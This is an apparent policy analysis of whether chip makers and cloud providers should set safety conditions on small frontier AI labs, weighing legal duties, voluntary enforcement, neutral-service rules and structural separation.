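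This is the clearest case of a chip maker setting a condition that lasts after the sale, but it is still small, and it took a lot of political pressure. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Google alone rents from SpaceX. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to fit chips with a way to verify their location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, has since said Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. Nvidia didn't respond to the claim. Congress may add the act to its annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense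 Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip restrictions for that bill.

On the same day, Jensen Huang told that committee that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that the government sets policy while Nvidia's job is to comply (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). This suggests that Nvidia would enforce a safety condition if a law required it, but would be slow to set one itself.

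If Nvidia did want a safety condition, it could impose one through its financing and its order book. When it supports a neocloud's credit, it could require the neocloud to put a safety clause in every lease above the trigger, as government contractors routinely pass terms down to subcontractors. A neocloud that ignored the clause could lose the credit support or its place in the queue for the next generation of chips, and nobody would have to touch the chips it already had. But Nvidia would be restricting its own customers at a time when it has more wafers and memory on order than it needs.

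## Should suppliers set safety conditions?

A supplier that can stop a reckless lab can also stop a careful lab whose models compete with the supplier's. So even if suppliers could enforce safety conditions, it isn't obvious that they should set them.

Writers on the subject take four broad positions. Some want governments to give suppliers legal duties, and others want suppliers to act on their own now. Competition scholars mostly want suppliers to serve all lawful customers equally, and several would also stop cloud companies from owning AI businesses. Few of these writers had small frontier labs in mind, so some of their arguments need adapting.

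### Legal duties

Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for legal duties in 2024. They point out that governments already make private companies help enforce the law. Airlines, for example, have to check who their passengers are, keep records, and refuse to let some of them board. Cloud companies could do similar work for AI, and because each one serves many labs, a regulator would have fewer companies to deal with. The proposal gives suppliers four roles:

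- As securers, they would protect a lab's weights, methods and data from thieves.
- As record keepers, they would note who rented how much compute, so that investigators could trace a model after an accident.
- As verifiers, they would confirm a customer's identity and check that its use of the chips matches what it told the government.
- As enforcers, they would limit or cut off compute for a lab that broke the rules.

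Cloud companies already do much of the first two roles for their own reasons. Verification would be newer, with spot checks for most large customers and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. To enforce conditions, a supplier could slow a customer down or stop one computing job instead of switching off a whole cluster. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement separate. A supplier might have to cut off a lab because of evidence from the police, while a lab that failed a check might be fined rather than cut off.

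The strongest argument for this scheme is that the supplier wouldn't have to decide whether a model is dangerous. Before a very large training run, it could ask for proof that the lab had notified the government, much as an airline asks for a passport. The government would write the rules and hear appeals. Some suppliers might welcome this, since Microsoft proposed know-your-customer checks for compute before Egan and Heim did.

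Heim and colleagues also worry about privacy. They warn that governments could misuse the information and that some of the measures under discussion in 2024 might be too broad. To show what governments can already demand, they cite US orders in 2022 that made Microsoft give access to more than 42,000 accounts under a foreign intelligence law. They propose covering only the few companies that rent enormous amounts of compute, and having suppliers report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Privacy law also protects people more strongly than companies, so a frontier lab has a weaker claim to privacy than an individual cloud user.

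The scheme has no legal basis today. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that no US authority could make a supplier halt an American lab's training run, and this is still true under current law.

### Acting before the law does

The case for suppliers acting voluntarily starts from that gap. California's governor vetoed proposed rules for computing clusters in 2024, and the state's current law exempts labs with little revenue from its more extensive requirements. A supplier can earn hundreds of millions of dollars from one large training run, while the public would bear most of the harm if the model proved dangerous.

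Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should use whatever influence they have to prevent harm directly linked to their products, even if a customer causes it. The principles concern human rights and aren't binding, but the same reasoning easily applies to a company that rents out the chips for a dangerous model.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, defended this kind of discretion when the company cut off services to an Israeli military unit. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft is not a government and that, like any company, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers." Musk claimed a similar right when he said SpaceX could take its chips back from an AI company that harmed humanity. Heim and colleagues suggest that, alongside the legal duties, suppliers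 voluntarily add safety requirements to their terms of service.

*Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) gives the best argument for private enforcement, though it concerns surveillance rather than AI labs. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel's Unit 8200 had strong reasons to collect more data, and courts tend to defer to the government in wartime. If no part of the state will restrain the unit, the company that provides its infrastructure may be the last check. A small AI lab can be under similarly little restraint when its investors want a release and the law requires little of it.

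Microsoft, however, had evidence that a customer was breaking its existing terms. A lab with an untested model may never hurt anyone, so a supplier that acts on the risk has to rely much more on its own judgement.

Berger is also unsure how well companies can make such decisions. If Microsoft objects to surveillance on its cloud, should it also object when the same agency uses Word? Berger proposes that companies publish policies in advance stating what customers may and may not do. Musk's undefined condition falls well short of this, and Euronews (2026) suggested that he may just have wanted some distance from a rival he was now supplying. Such a vague promise is easy for a supplier to make, and it doesn't specify which tests a lab should run.

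### Serving every lawful customer

Rules requiring neutral service go back at least to the Roman Empire. In the United States, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railways to charge reasonable prices and banned them from discriminating between customers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes similar rules for cloud companies and includes a draft bill. An article in Tech Policy Press goes further and calls for governments to regulate the cloud as a public utility.

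The argument against letting suppliers set safety conditions is strongest where customers have few alternatives. If a handful of companies control something that every AI lab needs, their right to refuse service lets them govern the industry without being elected. An electricity company supplies a factory with power but leaves it to public inspectors to judge whether the factory's products are safe.

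Companies do cut off customers for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of coding tools that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. According to Vanderbilt Law School, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *AI Neutrality* (2026) uses this as its case study in arguing for neutrality among companies that sell access to AI models. A Brookings article argues that these companies shouldn't be able to drop a customer because it competes with them. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, so it could one day need the same protection.

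Ramzanali's draft bill would forbid cloud companies to discriminate between "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service, and require them to publish their policies on refusing service. Whether this would outlaw safety conditions depends on how courts read "similarly situated". A cloud company could argue that a lab that has failed a safety test isn't in a similar situation to one that has passed. The lab that failed would reply that neither lab has broken any law.

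Another clause of the bill would cause more trouble, because it would stop cloud companies from using private information about customers' usage for business decisions, except to provide or improve the service. A supplier could be breaking this rule if it noticed from its billing records that a lab was training a very large model and then refused to renew the contract. Ramzanali also wants Congress to finish the 2024 know-your-customer proposal but remove its reports on AI training. Suppliers would then check who their foreign customers are but have no role in what those customers build.

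Utilities aren't completely neutral, though. A gas company can refuse to supply a building with a dangerous boiler because it can apply public safety standards for boilers without judging the owner. If governments wrote comparable standards for AI labs, neutral service would be compatible with most of what Heim and colleagues propose. For now, a neutral supplier would be serving labs that no public body has inspected.

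### Separating suppliers from labs

Some critics think that rules on equal treatment aren't enough, because a cloud company that also sells AI models will always have a reason to favour itself. The AI Now Institute (2023), which studies the power of technology companies, asked the Federal Trade Commission to explore structural measures aimed at the largest cloud companies and their AI models. Ramzanali also supports separating cloud businesses from AI businesses. Such separation has a long history in the United States, where in 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying coal from their own mines.

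Under Ramzanali's bill, cloud companies would have 12 months to give up any business that develops or sells AI models. The bill would also cover a "beneficial interest", which it defines as access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategy. This would probably include an investor with a board seat or regular access to a lab's plans.

The bill would force major changes on small labs' suppliers. Google would have to separate its cloud business from Gemini, and SpaceX couldn't both rent out Colossus and own Grok. Nvidia might be covered too, because the bill treats anyone with a beneficial interest in a cloud company as a cloud company, and Nvidia invests in several neoclouds as well as in most of the new labs.

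Separation would remove the worst conflicts of interest, but it could leave small labs with fewer chips. Ramzanali's bill doesn't apply to companies that only use their own computers, so SpaceX could comply by ending its leases and keeping Colossus for Grok, which would leave Reflection without a cluster. High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* objects that cloud companies build their services on top of each other, and no clear line separates basic infrastructure from the rest. The bill leaves a federal standards agency to describe the categories. Frontier labs mostly rent plain machines, which is the easiest category to define.

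A supplier that competes with a lab might enforce safety conditions too strictly. Separating computing suppliers from AI businesses would solve that problem, but a supplier with no AI business of its own would probably be too lenient, because it loses rent whenever it suspends a lab.

### Objections and replies

**Conflicts of interest.** The usual remedy for both kinds of bias is an outside assessor. In the Israeli case, Microsoft (2025) hired a law firm, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. That is better than deciding alone, but Microsoft chose and paid the reviewers and made the decision itself. An assessor that neither the supplier nor the lab can dismiss would be more convincing. Heim and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, in which a supplier and a lab with close financial ties agree to file false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower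 scheme, and they are open to using antitrust law to limit such partnerships. On this point they agree with the people who want separation.

**Lack of expertise.** Some suppliers know a lot about dangerous models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), but none from CoreWeave, Lambda or Nebius. The suppliers with the most expertise mostly compete with labs or own shares in them, while the more independent ones have little experience of testing models. Accepting a test from a qualified third party would help both groups. But there are few such testers, so labs would come to depend on them, and a small lab might have to wait for one.

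**Privacy.** A supplier can check invoices or ask for a certificate without opening a lab's files. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, examines how much more the US Constitution would let the government require of suppliers. A law that made them report how much compute a customer used, and when, would probably be valid, because these are plain facts that suppliers already record. Requiring them to judge whether a model could help criminals would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would force them to state an opinion. Lu thinks courts would probably strike down a general order to build a way around customers' encryption.

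The constitutional limits are looser for a company acting for its own reasons, because the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, restricts only the government and its agents. Courts have mostly accepted that technology companies that choose to scan for child abuse images aren't government agents, even though the law makes them report what they find. A supplier that checked its customers voluntarily could make the same argument, though it would still have to keep its contractual promises. A legal duty to inspect models would weaken that argument. No court has ruled on compute monitoring, so Lu's conclusions are predictions based on other kinds of cases.

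Safety rules usually cost a small company more, relative to its size, than a large one. Heim and colleagues accept that extra requirements could keep smaller companies out and concentrate power in the largest cloud providers. To limit this, they propose applying the rules only above a high compute threshold. Basic pre-release tests would add only about 1 percent to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations. A $20 million audit would add 12 percent, which is much harder for a lab without revenue to afford.

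A size threshold would leave incumbents with another advantage. Google and Meta train on their own chips, so voluntary conditions set by cloud providers would apply only to labs that rent. Heim and colleagues would fix this by treating a company's use of its own data centres as if it had rented them. Only a law could require that, which is a good reason to prefer legal duties to voluntary ones.

A government could use suppliers' power over labs to punish a lab it dislikes, as the Pentagon tried to do to Anthropic. Foreign governments have a similar fear. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) expected allies to be wary of letting Washington order a cloud company to cut off AI customers when nobody outside knew how Washington made such decisions. A group of French experts had already warned President Macron that the US know-your-customer plans threatened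 trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggest that labs report to their own governments instead, and that cloud companies only confirm that the reports exist.

American courts offer some protection against officials who press suppliers to punish a lab for its views. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech for them. The gun lobby group had claimed that a New York regulator pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its views. An appeals court later found the regulator immune from paying damages. Court review also works best against a written order, because a lab may never learn that an official telephoned its supplier, and a supplier that declines to renew a lease doesn't have to give a reason. Legal duties with published criteria would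 make informal pressure easier to spot.

### Where the positions part

Nearly everyone in the four camps distrusts a supplier that judges its own competitors, and no one defends secret or undefined conditions. The camps disagree mainly about how soon public regulation will arrive, whether a private judge can be impartial, and how much of the risk comes from small labs.

| Position | Will regulation arrive in time? | Can a private judge be impartial? | Are small labs a large part of the risk? |
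|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Yes, or soon enough to be worth building | Not needed, because the government sets the standard | Large enough to justify checks on the biggest runs |
| Voluntary action now | No | Yes, with an outside assessor | Yes |
| Neutral service | Yes, or the risk is small enough to wait | No | Smaller than the danger of private control |
| Separation | Much as for neutral service | Not while it competes with the lab | Smaller than the danger of concentrated power |

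The case for voluntary supplier conditions is weakest if a federal law is close. Congress has bills that would cover some small labs, and the new majority from January 2027 may be more willing to pass one. But a law also needs regulators, test standards and assessors, which take time to put in place, and Reflection and Thinking Machines could train very large models before any of these exist. Voluntary conditions would be most useful in that interval, especially if suppliers wrote them to expire or give way once a public standard took effect. Critics would reasonably worry that suppliers might keep this temporary power permanently.

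There is little evidence about whether suppliers would apply safety conditions impartially. No AI supplier has yet let an independent assessor decide a question about a frontier lab and then accepted a decision that cost the supplier money. A single case of a supplier suspending a profitable customer on an assessor's advice, or keeping a rival as a customer because it had passed the assessment, would be stronger evidence than any published policy.

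Opinions about small labs depend on which danger people have in mind. If the main worry is the first appearance of a new dangerous ability, the largest labs matter most, and supplier conditions are poorly suited to them because suppliers have more power over smaller labs. SpaceX, for example, could manage without Reflection as a customer, but losing Anthropic, which is due to pay about twenty times as much rent, would hurt its business badly.

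If the main worry is the spread of abilities that the leading labs already have, small labs matter more. The compute needed for a given ability is estimated to fall by two thirds each year. At that rate, if a model takes 64 days to train on 18,000 B200s today, training one with the same abilities on the same cluster would take about a week in two years. Since Reflection plans to publish its weights, the best time to check its models is before release, while they are still on a supplier's machines.
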